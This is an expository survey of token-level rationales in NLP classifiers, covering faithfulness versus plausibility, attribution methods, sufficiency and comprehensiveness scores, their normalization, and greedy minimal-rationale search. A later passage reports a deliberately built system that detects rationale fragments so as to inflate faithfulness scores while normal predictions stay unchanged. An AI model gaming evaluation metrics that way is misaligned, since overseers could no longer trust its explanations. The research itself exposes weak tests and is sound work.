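# Input-token rationales that keep a model's prediction: their faithfulness and their weak overlap with human annotations

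## Rationales, faithfulness and plausibility

In natural language processing, a rationale is a subset of the words in an input text, offered as the reason for a model's prediction. If a model labels a film review as negative, the rationale might be the words "a tedious experience". Researchers want rationales because a neural network computes its answer from a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from them.

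A rationale is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it agrees with what people regard as evidence. One popular check of faithfulness is to delete everything except the rationale and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, that counts as evidence that the model relied on those words. But rationales that pass this check often differ from the words people mark as evidence in the same text, which raises the question of which of the two, if either, explains the model.

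### From a text to a prediction

The models in most of this research are text classifiers. A classifier takes a text and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into an embedding (a list of numbers), combines the embeddings into a representation of the whole text, and computes from it one score $S_y$ for each class $y$. A function called softmax then converts the scores for the text $x$ into probabilities that add up to one:

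$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{S_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{S_{y'}(x)}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used small classifiers of this kind for sentences from film reviews in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, with embeddings of 60 numbers per word.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, represent a rationale as a binary mask over the input, with 1 for each token in the rationale and 0 for every other token. For the sentence "I hate the movie", the rationale "hate" is the mask 0, 1, 0, 0. A mask conveys very little information. One that selects "not" and "good" shows that both words mattered but omits that the first reverses the second. Partly for this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes richer formats that score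 pairs of tokens or phrases.

### Scoring tokens

Ordinary classifiers output probabilities but no mask, so a separate method has to produce the rationale. An attribution method scores each input token by its importance to a prediction. Three such methods recur in the literature on rationales.

The oldest of the three uses gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a token's embedding measures how much the score would change if the embedding moved very slightly. That gives one number per dimension of the embedding, and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two ways of boiling them down to one score for a word $w$ whose embedding has the entries $x_i$:

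$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left|\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The left-hand formula measures only sensitivity, while the right-hand one also takes the embedding's values into account. "The gradient" can therefore refer to more than one method, and these methods can rank the same words differently.

Many networks have an attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the token representations, so its weights can be read as importance scores without extra computation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) points out that a weight on a word's position is not quite a weight on the word, because each representation has usually mixed in information from other tokens before the attention layer weighs it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were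 frequently uncorrelated with gradient scores, and that very different sets of weights could yield equivalent predictions. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), contested their conclusion and proposed a small diagnostic network as another way to check whether attention weights are valid.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting random words from the text, running the model on each damaged copy, and fitting a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the outputs from which words are present. The weight of a word in $g$ is its score. The fit minimises

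$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is the mask that produced it, $f(z)$ is the model's probability for the class, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original $x$. The method has an obvious weak point, which its inventors acknowledge: if the model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, add that the scores often fail to sum to the model's actual output, and that a word absent from the input can still end up with a score above or below zero.

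To turn scores into a rationale, researchers usually keep the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. This makes the model's rationales easy to compare with human ones, but it also makes their length depend on how much text people marked, which varies widely between datasets. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales cover about 11% of the words in a collection of long film reviews and about 25% in a collection of short sentence pairs. Even if a model's prediction depends on a single word, its rationale is padded to length $k$ with the next highest-scoring tokens.

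### Where human rationales come from

People began marking rationales to train better classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to get more out of an annotator's time. An annotator who labels a review as positive has already read it and noticed some reasons, so they asked her to highlight those too. They instructed annotators to mark words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, such as "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

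One of the three researchers marked up 1,800 reviews in this way, averaging about eight and a half phrases per review. For each marked phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it, then trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier at the time) to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With the largest training set, accuracy on 200 unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the phrases took most annotators roughly twice as long as giving the label alone.

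The guidelines told annotators that "you do not need to go out of your way to mark everything", and allowed them to skim plot summaries. In a comparison of four annotators, the least thorough marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. The most thorough annotator caught 80% of the phrases marked by the least thorough, who caught only 40% of the other's, even when any overlap between two phrases counted as a match. In a few cases, one annotator cited a passage in support of a positive label and another cited part of the same passage in support of a negative one. So two careful people can produce quite different rationales for the same text.

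Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, recorded the marks by tagging each word as inside or outside a rationale, which amounts to the binary mask described above. They also modelled each annotator's style separately, since some words end up in a rationale only because an annotator dislikes stopping mid-phrase. One advantage of the marks was that other researchers could reuse them, since they didn't depend on any particular classifier.

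Other researchers used human rationales for a different purpose, to judge explanations. The ERASER benchmark, by DeYoung and colleagues, combines seven datasets with human rationales, including the film reviews. As Carton and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, people supply the correct labels in these datasets, so it makes intuitive sense to treat their reasons as authoritative too.

But the meaning of "rationale" has shifted. The 2007 annotators marked why a label was right, without seeing a model or needing to know how one worked. Their marks showed what a classifier should rely on, which made them useful as training data. A rationale that explains a finished model has to identify what that model did rely on.

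### Two properties that come apart

Most later work uses this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A rationale is therefore faithful to the degree that its tokens are the ones the model relied on for its prediction, and plausible to the degree that they agree with what people regard as evidence. Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing the chosen tokens with human rationales. Sun notes that this comparison is a proxy, since a reader can find a rationale convincing even if it doesn't match the annotators' marks.

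To show that a convincing explanation can be unrelated to what the model computed, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its output. By design, it highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the outputs with the nicer-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result. The example is artificial, but whenever nice-looking explanations tend to accompany correct answers, users will do better with them, whether or not the explanations are true of the model.

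A rationale can also look implausible because it faithfully shows a model relying on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. When they applied LIME to one of its predictions, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either topic. No annotator would mark them. LIME only approximates the model, but the training data make this result believable. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was a very good predictor in that dataset, though it would be useless elsewhere.

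This second case also shows why someone who checks a model for bias or shortcuts needs faithfulness first. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict. Suppose a model trained on such data uses the ID, but an explanation method designed to give plausible explanations shows the doctor a list of symptoms instead. The doctor will approve of the model because the explanation has hidden the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious.

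### Why agreement with people can't settle the matter

High overlap with human rationales doesn't show that a rationale is faithful, because the comparison involves only two sets of tokens and doesn't depend on how the model computed its answer. You could train a separate program to imitate annotators' highlighting and attach it to any classifier. Its rationales would score well on agreement even if the classifier decided by looking at message headers.

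Asking people to judge faithfulness directly is no better. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to any test of faithfulness that relies on human-provided correct answers, because an explanation method should work equally well on right and wrong predictions. Human rationales support the correct label, so when the model predicts a different one, they mark the text it should have used, which is little help in finding out what caused the error.

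Real texts tend to contain several sets of words that could each lead a model to the correct label, so neither accuracy nor agreement with human annotations shows which words the model used. The newsgroup classifier was highly accurate on words that nobody would have marked, and the film-review annotators had explicit permission to leave evidence unmarked. Agreement would be some evidence of faithfulness if a model were highly accurate and the marked words were the only ones in the text that revealed the answer, since the model would then have to use them. Low agreement doesn't show that a rationale is unfaithful, because the model may have used evidence that people didn't mark.

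Plausibility still matters because a reader has to be able to understand an explanation. Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness to the reader as complementary qualities that need separate evaluation. Palikhe and colleagues argue in their survey that the scale and architecture of current language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues had noted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg build on this, arguing that any simpler explanation loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

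Checking whether a model relied on a rationale requires running the model. Li and colleagues give an early example with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest network correctly classified it as very negative, but its gradient scores fell almost entirely on the second clause. A rationale built from the top-scoring words would therefore have been something like "the plot is interesting". When the researchers gave the network only that clause, it confidently predicted "positive", so whatever had made the full sentence negative was in the low-scoring part. This check did not use a human rationale. DeYoung and colleagues later adopted sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which quantify such checks by measuring how the prediction changes when researchers keep only the rationale or remove it.

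## Why keeping the prediction is a test of faithfulness

When Li and colleagues gave their network only the clause "the plot is interesting", the predicted label flipped. That result was enough to judge one sentence, but comparing explanation methods over thousands of texts requires numerical scores. DeYoung and colleagues use two, which anyone can compute from the model's outputs without human annotations or the correct label.

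### The two scores

Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts from the full text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text that remains after deleting the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is how much the predicted class's probability drops when the model is given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is how much it drops when the rationale is removed. A good rationale therefore has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. In both formulas, $\hat y$ is the class predicted from the full text, even if the model labels the shortened text differently.

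If the model gives its predicted class a probability of $c$, both scores lie between $c-1$ and $c$. A negative score means the model became more confident in that class after words were deleted. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive for comprehensiveness, since deleting the reasons for a prediction shouldn't strengthen it. With sufficiency, it happens whenever the deleted words counted against the predicted class, as a complaint does in a mostly positive review. A rationale that leaves out the complaint then scores better than the full text would, even though the complaint affected the model's probability.

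Carton and colleagues avoid this by treating negative differences as zero. They also subtract the sufficiency difference from 1, so that higher is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency and keeps the negative values. Anyone comparing published numbers has to check which version each paper uses.

Comprehensiveness descends from the training method of Zaidan and colleagues. If $\vec x$ is a review, $\vec v$ is the copy without a marked phrase, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the label, and $\vec w$ holds the classifier's weights, they asked for

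$$(\vec w \cdot \vec x - \vec w \cdot \vec v)\, y \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest acceptable gap in confidence. The subtraction is the same as in the comprehensiveness score, but the purpose is different. Zaidan and colleagues took the phrases as given and adjusted the classifier until deleting them mattered. DeYoung and colleagues take the classifier as given and measure whether deleting its own rationale matters.

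The pair of names comes from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, who stated both ideas as conditions on a good rationale $R$ with the remaining words $R^c$:

$$p_Y(\cdot \mid R) = p_Y(\cdot \mid X), \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the label $Y$ remains, and $h$ is a constant. The rationale should predict the label as well as the full text does, and the remaining words should predict it clearly worse. Since $Y$ is the label in the data, these conditions concern how much the words reveal about that label. The scores of DeYoung and colleagues concern how one trained model uses the words. That can be quite different from what the words reveal, because a phrase may show any reader the right answer while a particular model fails to use it.

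Both scores need a definite set of tokens, while attribution methods produce a ranking. Besides cutting the ranking at one fixed length, DeYoung and colleagues average over several cuts, at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. For comprehensiveness the average is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\Bigl(p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r_k)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the set of five bins and $r_k$ holds all tokens up to and including bin $k$. They define the average for sufficiency in the same way. The name for both is "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC, and the idea comes from work on image classifiers in which researchers removed regions of a picture in order of importance. Percentages make short and long documents comparable. The average grades an ordering of the tokens, though, and a reader who sees one highlighted phrase can't learn from it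 how good that phrase is.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier of film reviews that responds to three words and ignores all others. It computes the log-odds of "positive", which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + 2\,[\text{Spielberg}] + 1.5\,[\text{moving}] + 1.5\,[\text{superbly}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. A review with all three words gets $-1 + 5 = 4$, which converts to a probability of 0.982. Suppose an annotator marks "moving" and "superbly", since a director's name isn't an opinion about the film, while an attribution method returns "Spielberg", the word with the largest weight.

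| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.731 | 0.251 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| moving | 0.622 | 0.360 | 0.924 | 0.058 |
| moving, superbly (human marks) | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| Spielberg, moving | 0.924 | 0.058 | 0.622 | 0.360 |
| all three words | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.713 |
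| no words | 0.269 | 0.713 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

"Spielberg" alone is a prediction-preserving rationale because the probability, 0.731, is still above one half, so the label stays the same. But the probability falls by a quarter. Keeping the label and keeping the probability are separate tests, and neither implies the other, though people often conflate them. If a model goes from 0.51 on the full text to 0.49 on the rationale, the label changes even though the sufficiency score is an excellent 0.02.

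"Spielberg" is not among the human-marked words, yet the classifier uses all three words. Both rationales therefore contain only relevant words, but each is incomplete. The human marks score better, partly because there are two of them. If the attribution method may also return two words, it can return "Spielberg" and "moving", which beats the human marks on both scores and shares a word with them. The permitted length therefore affects the overlap as well as the scores.

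An average over the five cuts shows well whether the important words are near the top, but it barely depends on which one comes first. If the review has 100 words and 97 of them have no effect, the top 1% is a single word and the top 5% includes all three that matter. For the order "Spielberg", "moving", "superbly", the plain mean of comprehensiveness over the five cuts is $(0.101 + 4 \times 0.713)/5 = 0.591$. With "moving" first, it is 0.582.

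### From the same prediction to the same reasons

People who treat sufficiency as a sign of faithfulness rely on an argument of this form:

1. If the model relied only on the words in the rationale, deleting all the other words would leave the prediction unchanged.
2. Deleting all the other words left the prediction unchanged.
3. Therefore the model relied only on the words in the rationale.

This argument is invalid because it affirms the consequent (if A then B; B; therefore A). The invented classifier is a counterexample. If "the prediction" means the label, both premises are true, since keeping only "Spielberg" leaves the label unchanged. But the conclusion is false, because the classifier also relied on "moving" and "superbly".

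Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. If the prediction changes, the model can't have relied only on the rationale, which is why the experiment with "the plot is interesting" was convincing. But this inference depends on the first premise, which isn't guaranteed either, because deleting words leaves an unnatural text and the model may react to that as well as to the missing words.

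When a rationale passes this test, we know directly that its words are enough to make the model output this label. It is doubtful whether we can infer from this what the model did with the full text, which contained many other words.

A pass can still be good evidence for that step. Much of empirical science has the same invalid form: a theory predicts a result, the result turns up, and the theory gains credit according to how unlikely the result would have been if the theory were false. Write $F$ for the claim that the model relied only on the rationale. By Bayes' theorem,

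$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } F \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } F)}$$

If $F$ is true, a pass is nearly certain, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often a rationale passes when $F$ is false. You can roughly estimate this rate by testing random subsets of the same length. If one in twenty of them keeps the prediction, a pass multiplies the odds of $F$ by about 20, but if nine in ten do, it multiplies them by only about 1.1. This is a good reason to compute the scores for randomly ordered tokens too, as DeYoung and colleagues do.

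The calculation also assumes that someone proposed the rationale before testing it. If an algorithm tries subsets until one keeps the prediction, the subset it returns will always pass the test, so passing is no longer evidence of faithfulness, though it may still be informative that so few words were enough.

### The whole text passes, and so can several parts of it

The easiest way to pass the test is to use the entire text as the rationale. Its sufficiency score is exactly zero, and Yu and colleagues point out that it trivially satisfies their sufficiency condition. Comprehensiveness doesn't rule it out either, because deleting the rationale leaves no text. In the worked example, the whole text gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.713, the best available.

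What rules it out is brevity. Yu and colleagues add a compactness condition on the rationale's binary mask $z$:

$$\sum_i z_i \le s, \qquad \sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}| \le c$$

The first inequality limits how many words are selected, and the second limits how often the selection starts or stops. The limit on length bears directly on faithfulness, because a rationale that includes every word doesn't separate what the model used from what it ignored. The limit on starts and stops favors continuous phrases, which are easier to read, but a model's important words needn't be next to each other.

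A rationale can stay within the length limit and still contain padding. To detect it, Carton and colleagues delete a random share of the rationale's tokens, from none to all in steps of 5%, and measure how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness fall. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the tokens were irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness helps to tell which, because each token deleted from the rationale returns to the remaining text. If the returned tokens are predictive by themselves, the remaining text soon supports the prediction again and comprehensiveness falls quickly, which suggests redundancy. If they are irrelevant, comprehensiveness falls slowly. When the rationale's words are predictive only in combination, such as "not" and "good", sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness falls slowly.

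Redundancy is also a problem for short rationales. In the worked example, each of the three words keeps the label by itself, and so does every combination of them, so seven subsets pass. Passing therefore gives no reason to prefer "Spielberg" to "moving". Carton and colleagues show similar redundancy in a real text, a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had marked. The marked insult scored a perfect 1.0 on their reversed sufficiency scale, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the model could still detect an attack from the unmarked insult.

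Comprehensiveness tests for this. A low score suggests that the rest of the text still supports the prediction, although it doesn't identify the words responsible. Low scores seem to be common. Hsia and colleagues took the top-scoring 10% of tokens in film reviews as the rationale, and their model's average confidence in its predicted label was 85.8% on the rationale and 77.7% on the other 90% of the text. When the remaining text does nearly as well as the rationale, passing the sufficiency test is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

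Yu and colleagues had another reason for wanting comprehensiveness. They worked on select-then-predict models, in which one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words only. If the two parts train together, they can learn a code. Suppose the selector always picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then tell the label from the position, whatever the word is. This one-word rationale is sufficient and as compact as possible, but it explains nothing. Yu and colleagues also mention punctuation codes, such as a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. All these rationales fail the comprehensiveness condition because they leave out the words that really reveal the label.

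Comprehensiveness can also miss words that matter to the prediction. If a model gives the same output for a text with either of two words as for a text with both, deleting just one of them changes nothing. Each word alone therefore has a comprehensiveness score of zero, and only the pair gets a high score. Even someone who knows exactly how the model works would struggle to say which one-word rationale is correct.

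### Passing with no words at all

If only the constant in the invented classifier changed, from $-1$ to $+1$, an empty text would get log-odds of 1, and the classifier would label it "positive" with a probability of 0.731. An empty rationale would then keep a "positive" prediction, and so would "the" or any other word the classifier ignores. In general, a model with a default class will give that class to almost any rationale that contains no evidence for another class.

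The default also makes real rationales look better than they are. The full review now gets 0.9975 and "Spielberg" alone gets 0.9526, so the sufficiency score of "Spielberg" improves from 0.251 to 0.045, even though no word's weight has changed.

Carton and colleagues found a case like this in a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" from an empty input. The human rationale for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one" is empty because there is no attack to highlight. This empty rationale scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness.

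Their remedy is to measure how much the text as a whole contributes. They define the null difference as

$$\text{NullDiff}(x, \hat y) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \varnothing)\bigr)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty input, and rescale both scores:

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{\text{Comp}(x)}$$

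$\text{Suff}$ is their reversed version, 1 minus the loss of probability. Both denominators are equal to the null difference. As long as none of the differences is negative, the formulas therefore simplify to

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{p(\hat y \mid r) - p(\hat y \mid \varnothing)}{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)}{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \varnothing)}$$

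The full text raises the probability of the model's prediction above its level with no text. Normalized sufficiency is the share of this rise that the rationale produces by itself, and normalized comprehensiveness is the share lost when the rationale is removed from the full text. An empty rationale scores zero on both, even if the model gives the prediction a high probability with no text.

With the original constant of $-1$, the null difference is $0.982 - 0.269 = 0.713$. "Spielberg" gets a normalized sufficiency of 0.65 and the human marks get 0.86. With the constant at $+1$, the null difference is 0.266 and "Spielberg" gets 0.83. The correction works for the empty rationale but only partly for "Spielberg", whose score still differs between the two classifiers even though it supplies 2 of the 5 units of log-odds in both. The scores differ because probability flattens out near 1 as log-odds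 increase. The formulas also break down when the null difference is zero or close to it, because the model is then about as confident with no text as with the full text, which leaves little or no rise in confidence to divide among the words.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that scores can differ between models even when the explanations are perfect. They remove one feature at a time and average the drop in output over all the steps. Two of their toy models add up four features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. Because the models are linear, the true importance of each feature is known. Removing the first model's features from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Sufficiency is also worse for the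 first model, at 0.50 against 0.35. The scores differ only because the first model spreads its reliance over more features.

Interactions between features make the gap larger. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either feature of a pair is enough and another in which both are necessary. With the same weights on the pairs, the best possible ordering of features earns the either-or model a comprehensiveness of 0.6, while the worst possible ordering earns the other model 0.65. Real classifiers differ in a similar way: on one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Their solution is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and text:

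$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

A text with $N$ features has $N!$ orderings, so Edin and colleagues compute the limits exactly only for texts of up to 12 features. For longer texts, they approximate the limits with a search that keeps the most promising partial orderings. Rescaling scores by these limits can change which model appears to have the most faithful explanations, and they count eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalized scores across models. Rescaling matters much less when choosing between two explanations of one prediction, because their ranking stays the same when the model, the text and therefore the limits are the same.

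### Another route to the same label

Normalization doesn't help when the model processes the rationale differently from the full text. For example, a classifier might check for opinion words first and use the director's name only if there are none. On the full review, it uses "moving" and "superbly". Given "Spielberg" alone, it uses the name and predicts "positive" with high confidence. The rationale passes the test even though the model didn't use that word in the full review.

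Comprehensiveness would catch this case, since deleting "Spielberg" from the review changes nothing. But a model can also be built to behave differently on the leftover text. Hsia and colleagues did this by training a second classifier to recognise whether an input is a whole text, a rationale, or a text with its rationale removed. Their system passes whole texts to the original model, so the predictions and explanations are normally unchanged. It gives the matching label a probability of 1 if the classifier detects a rationale, and 0 if it detects leftover text.

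On film reviews, with rationales taken from attention weights, this trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 and left the model's predictive performance exactly where it was. Randomly chosen words went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick. The highest possible total is easy to work out. With sufficiency reversed so that higher is better, the probability from the full text cancels and the sum of the two scores is

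$$p(\hat y \mid r) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)$$

which can't exceed 1. On the film reviews the average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78, and on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages it rose from 0.05 to 0.88.

This manipulation was deliberate, so it isn't evidence that ordinary classifiers get their scores the same way. But it shows that both scores can change greatly while the model's behavior on normal texts stays the same. Comparing explanations of a single unmodified model is fairly safe from this problem, but training a model to get better scores is risky because the model may only have learned to handle fragments differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already reached a similar view in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, after reviewing the evaluation methods for these scores. They advised the field to make its tests less misleading instead of pursuing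 better results on unreliable ones.

### What the test assumes

A pass counts as evidence about the full text only if something connects the model's behaviour on the rationale with its behaviour on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that underlie faithfulness tests in general, and state them more explicitly than most people who use them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this were true, an explanation method would be unfaithful whenever it gave different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. But the assumption is false in general, because two programs can produce identical answers in different ways. It is even weaker when researchers have predictions for only a limited set of texts, as they often do. Hsia and colleagues built a system that agrees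 with the original model on whole reviews but works quite differently inside.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. This would close the gap in the argument from sufficiency if the rationale counts as similar to the full text. That similarity is plausible when the rationale is most of a short sentence, but much less so when it is one word from a review of several hundred. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of similar inputs with similar outputs but different explanations is enough to discredit a method, while a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs or even all of them.

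Jacovi and Goldberg place sufficiency and comprehensiveness under the *linearity assumption*, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The test needs this independence. If a word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it, then it has the same effect alone as in the full text, and the model can't reach the label in a different way when it sees only the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg say that this assumption has drawn justified criticism, and they don't necessarily endorse it.

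The invented classifier satisfies linearity exactly when contributions are measured in log-odds, since "Spielberg" always adds 2, but not when they are measured in probabilities. Deleting the three words one at a time lowers the probability by 0.101, 0.058 and 0.058, a total of 0.217, but deleting all three together lowers it by 0.713. Words can therefore appear to interact in probability scores even when the model is perfectly additive in log-odds. With a phrase like "not good", a model that handles negation correctly violates linearity in log-odds too.

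*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models that explain their own answers. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer, so it is hard to say which inputs are similar. These two objections are weaker for a fixed classifier that returns the same probabilities every time, though a classifier can also be sensitive to small changes in wording.

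Their objection to linearity is harder to answer. A large language model may ignore the input text and answer from what it learned in training. Such models can still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed, and can answer questions when the passage lacks the necessary information. This is the default-class problem again, except that the default can be a different, specific answer for each question. If a model gives the same answer with the passage deleted, then getting that answer from a rationale taken from the passage is no evidence that the rationale is faithful.

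## Finding the smallest set of tokens that keeps the prediction

You can search directly for a subset of tokens that passes the sufficiency test, rather than scoring tokens and testing the top few. The whole text always passes, so it makes sense to look for the smallest subset that does. This subset passes by design, but its size can show how little of the text is enough for the model to give the same answer.

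### The search problem

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, posed this problem for language models, which predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. A language model needs a new rationale for every token it predicts, whereas a classifier needs only one per text. One of their examples begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality". To predict "constitutionality", GPT-2, a 2019 language model, needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

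Let $y_t$ be the predicted token, $S$ a set of earlier positions, and $y_S$ the tokens at those positions. The best rationale is

$$\arg\min_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,t-1\}} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'} \, p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t$$

The condition is that $y_t$ must still be the most likely next token when the model sees only $y_S$, however far its probability falls.

Several subsets can tie for smallest, as the three single words do in the invented film-review classifier. Vafa and colleagues ask for only one solution.

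### Why nobody can search exactly

A context of 100 tokens has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$. Some models don't require searching them all. With the invented classifier, for example, you could rank the three weights. But a neural network can combine words in almost any way, so a method that works for every network has to handle those that allow no such shortcut.

Finding the smallest rationale is, in the worst case, at least as hard as the set cover problem. An example of set cover is a school that has to cover every subject with as few teachers as possible. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. A small network can take a list of teachers as input and output "yes" if they cover every subject. It needs one unit per subject, which switches on if the list contains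 a suitable teacher, and an output unit that switches on if all the others are on. The smallest set of names that keeps the "yes" is the smallest possible staff, so a fast method for finding the smallest rationale for every network would also solve set cover quickly.

Vafa and colleagues state that their problem is NP-hard and take their approximate method from the literature on set cover. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that it is NP-hard for neural networks, starting from the satisfiability of logical formulas. They also show that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size, where $n$ is the number of input features and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. Returning the whole text gets within a factor of $n$, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee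 much better than that for every network. As they point out, this doesn't determine how approximate methods perform in practice, and on real texts these methods do far better.

### Building up from nothing

The approximate method of Vafa and colleagues, greedy rationalization, starts with an empty rationale. In each round it tries adding every remaining token, one at a time, and keeps the one that makes $y_t$ most probable:

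$$S^{(n+1)} = S^{(n)} \cup \Bigl\{\arg\max_{k \notin S^{(n)}} \, p\bigl(y_t \mid y_{S^{(n)} \cup \{k\}}\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The search stops as soon as $y_t$ is the most likely token. In the worst case, this happens only when the rationale includes the full context.

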